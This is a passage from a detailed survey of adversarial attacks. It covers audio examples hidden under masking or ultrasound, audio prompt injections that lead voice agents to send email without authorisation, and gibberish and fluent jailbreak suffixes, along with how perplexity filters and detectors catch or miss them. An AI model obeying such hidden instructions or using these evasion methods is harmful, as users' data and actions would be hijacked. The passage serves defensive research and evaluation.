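Suppose the limit is 50 decibels next to a loud vowel and 10 decibels in a pause. Noise at 45 decibels during the vowel adds nothing to the penalty, while noise at 15 decibels in the pause exceeds the limit by 5 decibels. An $l_\infty$ budget would rank the vowel noise as worse because it doesn't account for what else the listener is hearing. In the last stage of their attack, Qin and colleagues remove the limit on the size of the noise.

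*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compares both kinds of attack on the same system. When the noise was penalised by its $l_2$ norm, it was on average 22.7 decibels quieter than the speech. The masked noise was only 7.1 decibels quieter, so it carried roughly 37 times as much energy, but listeners noticed it less often and ranked its sound quality higher.

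Some of the noise in a "masked" command can still exceed the limit, though. Schönherr and colleagues varied how far it could exceed their thresholds and measured the word error rate of the system's transcripts against the intended command. The rate was 11% with an allowance of 40 decibels. It rose to 93% with 10 decibels and the same number of optimisation steps, so few of the commands got through intact at that setting. Qin and colleagues penalise noise above the limit but do not forbid it. Both attacks can therefore give up some concealment to succeed more often, and a listening test is needed to find out how much.

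### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people listen through headphones in a soundproofed chamber and type what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for those with hidden commands, and nobody made out any of the commands. Even when the researchers played the added noise on its own, no one recognised any speech in it.

In a separate test, listeners compared the sound quality of several versions of a recording with the original. They usually rated the masked versions below the original but above versions made without masking. So people could hear that something was wrong with a recording without knowing that it contained a command.

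Two later studies tested more directly whether people notice the noise. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, told them to use headphones, and excluded three who failed check questions. Ettenhofer and colleagues recruited 25 coworkers and friends, about two-thirds of whom used headphones. Both studies compared masked noise with an attack like Carlini and Wagner's, which only keeps the noise small.

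| Judgement | Study | Unaltered speech | Small added noise | Masked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds clean when heard alone | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| Sounds clean when heard alone | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Sounds identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Sounds identical to the original | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 0% | 44% |
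| Listener identifies the original in a pair (chance is 50%) | Qin and colleagues | – | 82% | 66% |
| Listener identifies the original in a pair (chance is 50%) | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% |

Masking helped on nearly every measure, but "imperceptible" was only partly true. In both studies, people who could compare the two versions picked out the original more often than chance.

Judgements of a recording heard alone are probably the most relevant to an attack, since a victim at home has no original to compare it with. On this measure, masked noise did almost as well as clean speech in the 2019 study and far worse in the 2023 study. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Qin and colleagues asked whether there was any background noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues asked about "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", which invites suspicion. Ettenhofer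 and colleagues also attacked a different system with a different version of the method, and each of their percentages for this question rests on only 50 judgements.

Listeners' judgements also depend on what other recordings they hear. When Qin and colleagues repeated their test with much noisier attacks included, only 6% of listeners heard noise in the clean recordings, down from 19%. The researchers think the obvious cases made the clean ones easier to recognise. People also got slightly better at spotting attacks in the second half of the original test, but a victim who hears one odd recording has had no such practice.

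In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) responded to these listening tests by lowering every masking limit by 12 decibels, which allows the hidden noise about a sixteenth of the energy. The noise still made four programs that remove background noise from speech, for example in video calls, output gibberish. In a small study, audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear the added noise, though results varied between participants and samples. However, making a program output gibberish is easier than making it output a chosen sentence. When the researchers tried to produce particular speech, the result could score well on automated measures without sounding like the target. Anyone on a call would also notice the gibberish, even if they could not hear the noise that caused it.

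### From a file to a room

Most of these masked attacks reached the system as audio files. When a loudspeaker plays the recording instead, echoes blur it, and the loudspeaker and microphone change its balance of frequencies. The masked attacks by Qin and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time as files and 0% in simulated rooms.

To make attacks that survive echoes, the researchers optimised the noise over many randomly generated rooms, so that it did not depend on any one room's acoustics. This raised the success rate in new simulated rooms to 63%, but listeners reported noise in every judgement of these recordings. Adding masking lowered success to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise 83% of the time. Stronger noise survives echoes better but is easier to hear, and masking did not remove this trade-off.

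The attacks also worked better in simulated rooms than in a real one. Ettenhofer and colleagues played their recordings in a small office with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker. Attacks that had done fairly well in simulation never produced the full target sentence, though they often produced single words from it. The researchers then narrowed the range of simulated echoes to match the office. With the best setting, 8.4% of plays produced the exact sentence, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. These recordings used no masking, and people in the listening test had rated only 2% of unmasked recordings clean.

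The garbled commands of Abdullah and colleagues did much better through a loudspeaker. Across seven systems, 35 of 39 recordings still worked, although for one system the researchers had to use less distorted versions. The microphone was only a foot away, but a more basic advantage was that the commands did not have to be quiet, because the attacker accepts that people will hear the sound and relies on their not understanding it.

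### Voice-driven language models

Newer language models can process speech directly, and some can also search the web or send email. Users also give these models recordings that other people have made, such as meetings or online videos. If an attacker alters such a recording, the sound does not have to travel across a room, but the attack has to work whatever the user asks.

In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add noise to the harmless spoken sentence "How's the weather today?" so that a model responds with harmful content. They imagine the recording spreading in a viral video. As with a disguised television advertisement, the recording only has to sound ordinary to the people playing the video.

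The test of this was weak. Six people were asked whether the recording sounded like "How's the weather today?", and all of them said yes. This shows that the words were clear, but the listeners were not asked about noise, which was probably easy to hear because it could reach about a fifth of the highest level the file can hold. An automated measure of intelligibility gave about 0.70, where undistorted speech scores 1.

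The attack succeeded about 60% to 78% of the time on average across five models and two sets of harmful requests, depending on which automated judge scored the answers. The researchers had full access to the models and supplied the recordings as files. They left defences to future work. A harmful reply to a question about the weather might alert the user even if the recording did not.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user is present and may hear the altered recording. The attack, AudioHijack, hides an indirect prompt injection in a recording by reshaping the sound with short, changing echoes that resemble a room's reverberation. People are used to echo in recordings and have little reason to suspect it.

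The tests covered 13 models, with user requests that had played no part in creating the recordings. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, though one older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control. Recordings made on freely available models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, which took unauthorised actions such as sending email in 41% to 65% of trials.

The evidence that people would miss the attack comes entirely from software. For speech, the researchers report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels, so the alteration was much quieter than the speech. They calculated this against a version of the recording with ordinary echo added, so the ratio measures how closely the attack resembles an echoing recording, not whether a listener would find the echo odd. The 2023 listening study also gives reason for caution about such ratios, because people preferred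 the recordings with far more noise energy.

Ling and colleagues reused the idea behind DolphinAttack, but with frequencies between 17,000 and 22,000 hertz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. They measured how microphones distort such signals and corrected for it in advance, so that whole spoken prompts came through clearly. The assumed listener is anyone near the device. Since people hear little or nothing at these frequencies, the signal can be strong enough to cross a room without the trade-off between strength and audibility that limited masked noise.

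They also ran a listening test in which 32 people sat a metre from a loudspeaker and heard two labelled recordings, one with only background sound and one that also had a hidden prompt. The participants then heard a third recording and said which of the two it matched. Across five kinds of background, they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When they compared the labelled recordings directly, their average rating was at least 4.92 out of 5, where 5 means indistinguishable. The participants were aged 21 to 63, and high-frequency hearing declines with age, so the result may not hold for children or teenagers.

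Commercial models answered up to 94% of harmful requests, and their answers scored up to 0.925 out of 1 for how specific and convincing they were. Moving the loudspeaker from one metre to four lowered Grok-4's answer rate only from 78% to 76%. But as with the weather question, a nearby user could still notice the answer.

### Filters, detectors and confirmation

A microphone's usual filter removes frequencies that speech does not need, but it acts too late to stop DolphinAttack's ultrasonic commands. Ling and colleagues explain that the microphone's diaphragm and amplifier distort the ultrasound before it reaches the filter, which creates a copy of the command in the range of ordinary speech. Abdullah and colleagues thought that filtering, an obvious defence against ultrasound, would easily stop the attack.

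Some detectors look for a match between the recovered speech and leftover high-frequency sound, but the filter can remove that sound. Of three devices that Ling and colleagues tested, only one, a phone, kept enough of it for such a detector to work in principle.

Voice activity detection does not stop garbled commands either. Many voice systems use it to find the parts of a recording that contain speech and drop the rest. Abdullah and colleagues ran one such program on 36 of their recordings, and it correctly located the speech in all of them, even though people heard only noise. The researchers thought it more promising to check whether a sound came from a loudspeaker, which can leave traces at very low frequencies that most human voices do not produce. That check does not depend on what the command sounds like, but it could also reject legitimate users.

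Removing frequencies within the range of speech might disrupt attacks that rely on added noise. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined an attack called AdvWave-P, which limits the size of its noise but does not use masking. The attack succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests to the model Qwen2-Audio. Deleting the highest of eight frequency bands from the noise reduced the success rate to 5.4%, and deleting other bands could also reduce it sharply.

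This experiment tested the attack and is not a usable defence, because the researchers could edit the noise without changing the speech, whereas a defender has only the mixture. An attacker who knew about a filter could also design around it. In a pilot with 20 requests, attacks confined to one or two bands did poorly, but attacks confined to random selections covering about half of the sound's time-frequency range succeeded 86% of the time on average. Those selections were scattered, so the pilot does not show how well an attack could adapt to a single cut-off.

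Chen, Wang and colleagues tested several defences against AudioHijack's echo-like alterations. Warning the model about injected instructions, with examples, had little effect on most types of attack. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. They also tried a detector designed for speech recognition, which distorts the recording and looks for a large change in the output. It performed barely better than chance.

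The best detector measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording compared with the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When a simulated attacker who knew about the detector deliberately drew less attention to the recording, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

Voxtral-Mini showed some resistance without any added defence. Recordings meant to make a model read the user's calendar and email the contents to someone else worked 95% and 83% of the time on two other models, but only 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Such a request can expose a well-hidden attack, just as a home assistant can expose one by confirming a purchase aloud. But the request depended on Voxtral-Mini's own output, which the attacker's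 recording was already influencing. An email program that required confirmation for every message would not depend on the model in this way, but it would interrupt users more often.

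## Text: gibberish suffixes and the perplexity filter

Attackers can hide faint noise in a picture or a recording, but not in written text, because text consists of separate symbols and a reader can almost always see when one has replaced another. Researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore settled for changes that keep the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms. A jailbreak doesn't need even that disguise, because the attacker is the person typing the prompt. The first automated jailbreaks that worked reliably across many models were strings of obvious nonsense, and defenders soon built filters to detect them.

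### Why automated search produces gibberish

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The search starts from a row of placeholder tokens, and in each round it tries many single-token replacements and keeps the best. As in attacks on images, the model's gradient indicates which changes are worth trying.

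The "best" replacement is the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to agree tends to continue. Grammar, meaning and resemblance to human writing don't affect this score. Vicuna, one of the models that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10<sup>90</sup> suffixes of 20 tokens. Hardly any of them are readable, so a search that doesn't select for readability will nearly always end on an unreadable suffix.

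Some suffixes were partly readable. Zou and colleagues noticed fragments that resembled instructions about how to start the reply, and had the impression that these appeared more often when a single suffix had to work for several requests and several models. The gibberish was a by-product of the search objective, and a jailbreak can work without it.

Zou and colleagues also suspect that an assumption about what attacks look like delayed the discovery of such attacks. Junk text is a poor test of a text classifier because it has no correct category. Researchers had therefore concentrated on attacks that stay close to an original text, and they may have kept this habit when they attacked chatbots, where it served no purpose.

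The suffixes worked well on many models of the time, including some that the researchers could reach only through a public interface. The researchers found the suffixes using smaller, freely available models, then tried them on others. When they tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests and GPT-4 with 46.9%, but Claude 2 with only 2.1%.

### Measuring how unlikely a text is

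A person can recognise a GCG suffix at a glance, and a language model can do something similar with probabilities. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how probable the actual tokens were. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given all the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The simplest perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold.

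Because the formula averages over the whole text, a long prompt can dilute a short stretch of nonsense. If a prompt has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, lowering the probability of 20 adjacent tokens to 0.001 raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 10 to about 16. But any window of ten tokens within those 20 has a perplexity of 1,000. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the same 20 improbable ones and with the rest still at 0.1, the overall perplexity is $10^{1+40/n}$.

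| Length of prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of ten tokens inside the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 tokens | 25 | 1,000 |
| 200 tokens | 16 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 11 | 1,000 |

An attacker could get a suffix past a whole-prompt filter by surrounding it with ordinary text. A windowed filter prevents this by cutting the prompt into short chunks and rejecting it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. But a harmless 200-token prompt cut into 10-token chunks has 20 chances to be rejected, and a single serial number or line of code may be enough.

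### The first filters

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 1,407 prompts they had made with GCG. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them scored above 200, excluding some that still ended in the search's starting placeholder.

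Some ordinary prompts had perplexity scores ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases. Prompts containing foreign languages, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols also scored high. Any threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also reject many of these ordinary prompts.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how little perplexity has to do with what a reader notices. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to about 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd", a typo many people would overlook, raises it almost eightfold, to about 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000, which was almost exactly the best single threshold for the data Alon and Kamfonas collected, would reject the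 misspelled sentence.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by training a classifier on perplexity and length. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a complete request plus a suffix, while many ordinary prompts with huge perplexity scores were very short. In the test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. On a measure that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, it scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

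The same classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data because they were in ordinary prose, with perplexity similar to that of harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas listed this failure among their main findings and added that their method would not work on attacks generated to be as fluent as human text. They described the classifier as a detector for one kind of attack. Its use of length adds a second assumption about what that attack looks like, since an attacker may be able to use a shorter suffix.

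Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both whole-prompt and windowed filters, with windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest score in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter served only to catch suffixes. A harmful request without a suffix always passed, leaving the model's safety training to refuse it.

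The researchers tested prompts made with GCG on five models. At most 1% passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter. Of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, an average of 93.7% passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. These rates varied by model. For example, the windowed filter let through 97.5% of harmless prompts with one model and only 83.9% with another.

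### An attacker who knows about the filter

These first results came from attacks whose search took no account of the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which added fluency to the quantity that the search minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to agree to the request, and the second falls as the prompt's perplexity decreases. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

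With $\alpha$ at 0.1, nearly every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed filter. The fluency term also weakened the attack so much that it worked about as often as the same requests with no suffix. Larger values of $\alpha$ weakened it further. The search could find suffixes that worked and suffixes that looked normal, but rarely ones that did both.

Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised its average success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If passing the filter and succeeding against the model were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would have done both. Plain requests without a suffix all passed the filter, and they succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% of the time on Guanaco, the two models the researchers had used in the suffix search. On this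 rough estimate, an attacker would have gained little by adding a suffix.

This was very different from research on images, where attackers had broken nearly every detector once they knew how it worked. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to weak search methods for text. An attack on an image can adjust thousands of pixel values by small amounts and satisfy two goals at once, whereas a search over text has to jump from one token to another. They left open whether better search methods would appear, and wrote that if such methods did, language models' security would come to resemble that of image classifiers.

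### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that passes 93.7% of harmless prompts has a false positive rate of 6.3%. Whether this is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack. Out of a million prompts, it will correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag 6.3% of the other 999,000, or about 63,000. That is about 63 false alarms for each real attack. In general, the number of false alarms per attack caught is

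$$\frac{f\,(1-b)}{d\,b}$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate, $b$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, and $d$ is the share of attacks that the filter catches. For the windowed filter, with an average false positive rate of 8.9%, the answer is about 89. If one prompt in 25 were an attack, the whole-prompt filter would produce only about 1.5 false alarms per attack, so the calculation depends heavily on a number that outsiders usually don't know.

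Judging by the prompts that scored highest in Alon and Kamfonas's data, the false alarms would also fall mainly on people who write code, make spelling mistakes, use mathematical notation or write in languages other than English.

Jain and colleagues concluded that a service could not refuse every flagged prompt. They suggested treating a high score as a reason to apply another defence, or as one sign among several that a user is malicious. For example, a second language model can paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the same as for requests without a suffix. When the researchers paraphrased every harmless prompt, the quality of the answers fell by about 10%. If a service paraphrased only flagged prompts, most users would notice no difference, and users whose prompts the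 filter flagged by mistake would get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

### Limiting cost instead of appearance

Jain and colleagues also questioned whether a threat model for chatbots should restrict how an attack looks. Nobody inspects the prompts that users send to a language model, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. The only limit on the attacker is the maximum prompt length, which is usually too high to matter.

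They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead, measured by how many times the attacker may run a model. The version of GCG they tested needed 513,000 model evaluations. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. When attacks need this much computation, a defence that makes the search several times longer could deter many attackers, even if someone with unlimited resources could still get through.

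The computation needed to create an attack limits attackers whatever the attack looks like, but they may have to do it only once. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix for many requests and found that it also worked on other requests, so the average computation per request falls each time someone reuses it. Reuse is risky, though, because a developer who discovers the suffix can block that exact string. Alon and Kamfonas thought it likely that developers had already done this with a suffix that Zou and colleagues had published.

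The claim that nobody inspects prompts also applies only to jailbreaks, because people may also read the web page or email that carries an indirect prompt injection. Even for jailbreaks, a perplexity filter again limits how an attack can look, though the limit now depends on the probabilities a program assigns to the text rather than on what a person would notice.

### Fitting the attack to the filter

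To compare jailbreak attacks fairly, Boreiko and colleagues built a threat model around both of these limits, fluency and compute. They saw problems with using a large language model to measure perplexity, because scores from different models are not comparable and it is hard to tell why a model has given a text a high score.

They used a much simpler model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens. Apart from technical adjustments, the probability of a token is the share of times it follows the previous token in a large body of text:

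$$p(x_i\mid x_{i-1})\approx\frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1},x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

The perplexity measure uses counts of token pairs from a trillion tokens of text. In English, "the" very often follows "of", so that pair adds little to the perplexity, while "of" followed by a closing bracket adds a lot. The measure doesn't depend on which chatbot someone attacks, and anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt score highly. The researchers set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes.

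The success rate of existing attacks that ignored the filter fell to about zero. The researchers then adapted the attacks to search for strings within the perplexity limit. After that, the filter reduced the strongest attack's average success rate across ten models only from 0.89 to 0.82.

Boreiko and colleagues found that the effective attacks relied on rare word pairs, including some typical of Reddit posts or program code. People do write such pairs, so a threshold that lets through nearly all natural text has to allow them, and an automated search can look for the ones that help. This may also be why automated search still did better under the filter than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. Those attacks produce more natural prose, but the filter required only that a prompt be no stranger than the oddest texts people write.

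The two teams reached such different conclusions partly because Jain and colleagues had used a weak optimiser. Their attack also included a fluency term that pushed perplexity down throughout the search, even for prompts that would already have passed the filter. An attacker only needs to get below the threshold, and lowering perplexity further leaves fewer ways to fool the model. The same applies to masked noise in speech attacks, which carries no penalty for the attacker as long as it stays below the hearing limit.

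The choice of models mattered too. Jain and colleagues ran their search on two small models from 2023, while the later average covers ten. Boreiko and colleagues also used a looser filter, which leaves an attacker more room. It rejected about one natural text in 1,000, while Jain and colleagues' filter rejected about one harmless prompt in 16. A two-word model is also a cruder measure of fluency, because a string can consist entirely of plausible word pairs and still make no sense as a sentence. The drop from 0.89 to 0.82 therefore doesn't show how well the same attack would work against the stricter windowed filter of 2023, but it does show that the earlier failure of an adaptive attack was not evidence of a general limit on what attackers could achieve.

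### What the filter still stops

A perplexity filter remains useful against people who copy a published suffix or run published software unchanged. For this reason, Alon and Kamfonas argued for testing defences against attackers with modest computing budgets. They made their own 1,407 prompts in 50 hours on a single graphics processor, using the standard settings.

With the looser threshold, this protection also causes few false alarms. If the false positive rate is 0.1% and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the filter would raise about one false alarm for each real attack, provided that attackers had not adapted. Lowering the threshold would leave adaptive attackers fewer strings to choose from, but it would cause more false alarms.

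How long the perplexity filter remains effective depends on how many attackers adapt. Zou and colleagues released GCG's software with their paper, and someone could publish an adapted version that others could run just as easily. A developer who tested the filter only on old suffixes would still record near-perfect detection after that.

### Suffixes designed to be fluent

Several later attacks are designed to produce fluent text. AutoDAN builds a suffix from left to right, picking each token both for its effect on the target model and for how natural it sounds. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the suffixes.

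*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,012 prompts from five kinds of suffix attack, including GCG and these two, and on 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have about the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks. The harmless prompts included questions in many languages, which often have high perplexity.

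The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. For whole-prompt perplexity, the result was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. This was largely because of how the researchers had selected the harmless prompts, so it doesn't show that perplexity would be useless on ordinary traffic. But the selection makes it possible to test whether anything else about the text gives these attacks away.

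Windowed perplexity did much better, at 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window size for each model. Even fluent suffixes often contain a few improbable tokens, which averaging over the whole prompt hides. The best size was one token for two models, ten for three and 15 for the sixth, so a developer would have to tune it for each model. If the window is too long, it mixes the suffix with the ordinary words before it, and if it is too short, the filter reacts to any unusual word.

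Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed looking for a lasting change instead of a high peak. Their detector tracks entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It compares each value with the typical entropy in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of a conversation, and expresses the difference as a standardised score $Z_t$. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

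$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

In ordinary text, positive and negative scores tend to cancel out, and the total keeps returning to zero. If a suffix raises the score by an average of 0.5 per token, the total reaches about 20 after 40 tokens. The average over a window would stay at about 0.5, which ordinary text can easily reach by chance. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, and the suffix begins roughly where the total was last at zero.

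This detector scored 0.82 to 0.91. It beat the best windowed filter on LLaMA-2-7B (0.88 against 0.77) but did slightly worse on Vicuna-7B (0.82 against 0.85). Most of the improvement came from keeping a running total, not from measuring entropy. When the total instead tracked how improbable each token was, the quantity that perplexity averages, the score on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92. So the tokens of a fluent suffix were statistically unusual, but the older filters combined the token scores in a way that lost much of that signal.

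*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also drops the single score for the whole prompt. Its detector marks a token as suspicious if the model assigns it a low probability, taking neighbouring tokens into account. A developer could then remove the suspicious part or examine it more closely without rejecting the whole prompt.

A detector that looks for lasting shifts still raises false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks and false alarms, about 20% of the alarms were for harmless prompts. But half of the test prompts were attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were, the same error rates would produce about 257 false alarms for each attack caught. Real traffic should be easier, since the harmless prompts in the test were deliberately difficult, but a developer could hardly block users on this signal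 alone.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts a slower guard model should check. They tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. With one version of Llama Guard as the guard model, the detector avoided 42% of the checks with little or no loss in overall accuracy, compared with 18% for the best windowed filter. With another version, the detector avoided 34% and the filter 14%.

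All the attacks in that stream had suffixes, which favours this arrangement. A jailbreak in ordinary prose might cause no lasting shift in entropy, and then the guard model would never check it, even if it could have recognised the request as harmful. A developer who used the detector to save computation could therefore make the system weaker against attacks that don't look like suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues limit their threat model to suffixes appended to a user's prompt, and they warn that attackers may learn to keep the shift in entropy small.

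### When the attack is the more fluent text

A perplexity filter may have nothing to detect when an attack has no gibberish suffix. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested one on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Across six models and five thresholds, the filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. Every combination used the same prompts, so the sample is 100 prompts rather than 3,000, but the result agrees with that of Alon and Kamfonas, who reported 23 misses out of 23 three years earlier.

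Pratap and colleagues also report that the attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the filter and 13.3% with no defence. The filter had blocked nothing, so the difference must have another cause, such as variation between runs. A developer who looked only at the success rates might have concluded that the filter helped slightly.

An attack text can have lower perplexity than a genuine one. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examines documents that an attacker plants in a collection from which an AI system retrieves information. For a set of general questions, a planted document had higher perplexity than a genuine one about 55% of the time, close to chance. For a second set, the figure was 76%, but there was still a large overlap between the two kinds of document.

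For financial questions, the figure was only 20%. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, while the genuine financial texts averaged 20.1 and varied far more. A filter that rejects improbable text missed every planted document in this set. A developer could reverse the filter to reject unusually fluent text, but according to *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, it would then penalise the most reliable genuine documents.

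## Fluent jailbreaks and defences that expect odd text

A jailbreak can also read like ordinary writing. The user might ask the model to play a character who answers every question, set the request in an invented emergency, argue that answering would do some good, or split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions. Pratap and colleagues call a prompt a semantic jailbreak if its perplexity is ordinary and it contains no short passage whose removal would make the attack fail. Such a prompt works through its overall meaning, so a defence that looks for strange or fragile text has little to detect.

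### Readable attacks from 2023 onwards

People were already sharing role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now" when Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023. Automated attacks that write readable prompts followed in October, when the first perplexity filters were only a month or two old. In one of them, PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's replies. Another, AutoDAN, starts from jailbreaks that people have written and evolves them by rewording and recombining their sentences. (This is not the suffix attack of the same name.)

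These prompts were more readable than GCG's, but not always fluent throughout. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) moved a ten-token window along each prompt, one token at a time, and recorded the highest perplexity of any window. They set the filter's threshold to reject 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives attack success rates on two models, with and without this filter.

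| Prompt | Vicuna-13B, no filter | Vicuna-13B, filter | Qwen-7B, no filter | Qwen-7B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 34% | 34% | 43% | 43% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| PAIR | 66% | 19% | 57% | 19% |
| LatentBreak | 75% | 67% | 87% | 84% |

AutoDAN's prompts are very long, so their average perplexity is low even when they contain a strange passage. Measuring perplexity over a window of text detected such passages every time. With the filter in place, an attacker would have done better with the plain request than with PAIR.

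LatentBreak, the researchers' own attack, replaces single words with near-synonyms, such as "letter" for "message", and keeps replacements that make the target model's internal representation of the prompt more like that of a harmless request. A second model checks that the meaning stays the same. The attack needs access to the target model's internals, and it did much worse on some models, succeeding only 8% of the time on Llama 2 with the filter on. The filter's threshold depends on only three harmless prompts (0.5% of 600), so another sample could give somewhat different results. Still, natural prompts with a few changed words mostly passed a filter that stopped the longer attacks.

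### Low perplexity and readability

Text can have low perplexity and still make little sense to a reader. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, demonstrated this with BEAST, an earlier attack that searches for text that is both harmful and probable. They had GPT-4o score texts for readability from 0 to 5 and filtered them by score. They then adjusted this filter and a perplexity filter so that each caught 80% of the attacks, and measured how much legitimate text each also rejected.

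| Attack text | Legitimate text rejected by perplexity filter | Legitimate text rejected by readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST jailbreaks | 99% | 5% |
| Adversarial Decoding jailbreaks | 99% | 25% |
| BEAST documents planted for retrieval | 13% | 0% |
| Adversarial Decoding documents planted for retrieval | 17% | 63% |

The readability filter worked well against BEAST, but Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, Adversarial Decoding, to pass it. The attack builds a text token by token and scores each candidate for readability and for its effect on the target. The readability score comes from a small open model prompted to answer yes or no to whether the text is readable. Although the search did not use GPT-4o, the resulting text was much harder for GPT-4o to separate from legitimate text. For planted documents, the readability filter now performed worse than the perplexity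 filter.

GPT-4o also rated text more harshly than people did. Three student volunteers rated texts that the researchers had generated at several levels of the small model's score. At the level above which Adversarial Decoding gets no further reward, the students' average rating was 3.9 out of 5 and GPT-4o's was 2.1. A prompt that GPT-4o rates poorly may therefore seem fairly normal to a human moderator, although three volunteers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

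Researchers also disagree about which attacks are readable. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, rate PAIR's readability as "medium", while Zhang and colleagues list it as readable. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG because all three tend to leave statistical traces. The sliding-window results partly support that grouping, even though a person could easily tell PAIR's prose from GCG's gibberish.

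### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

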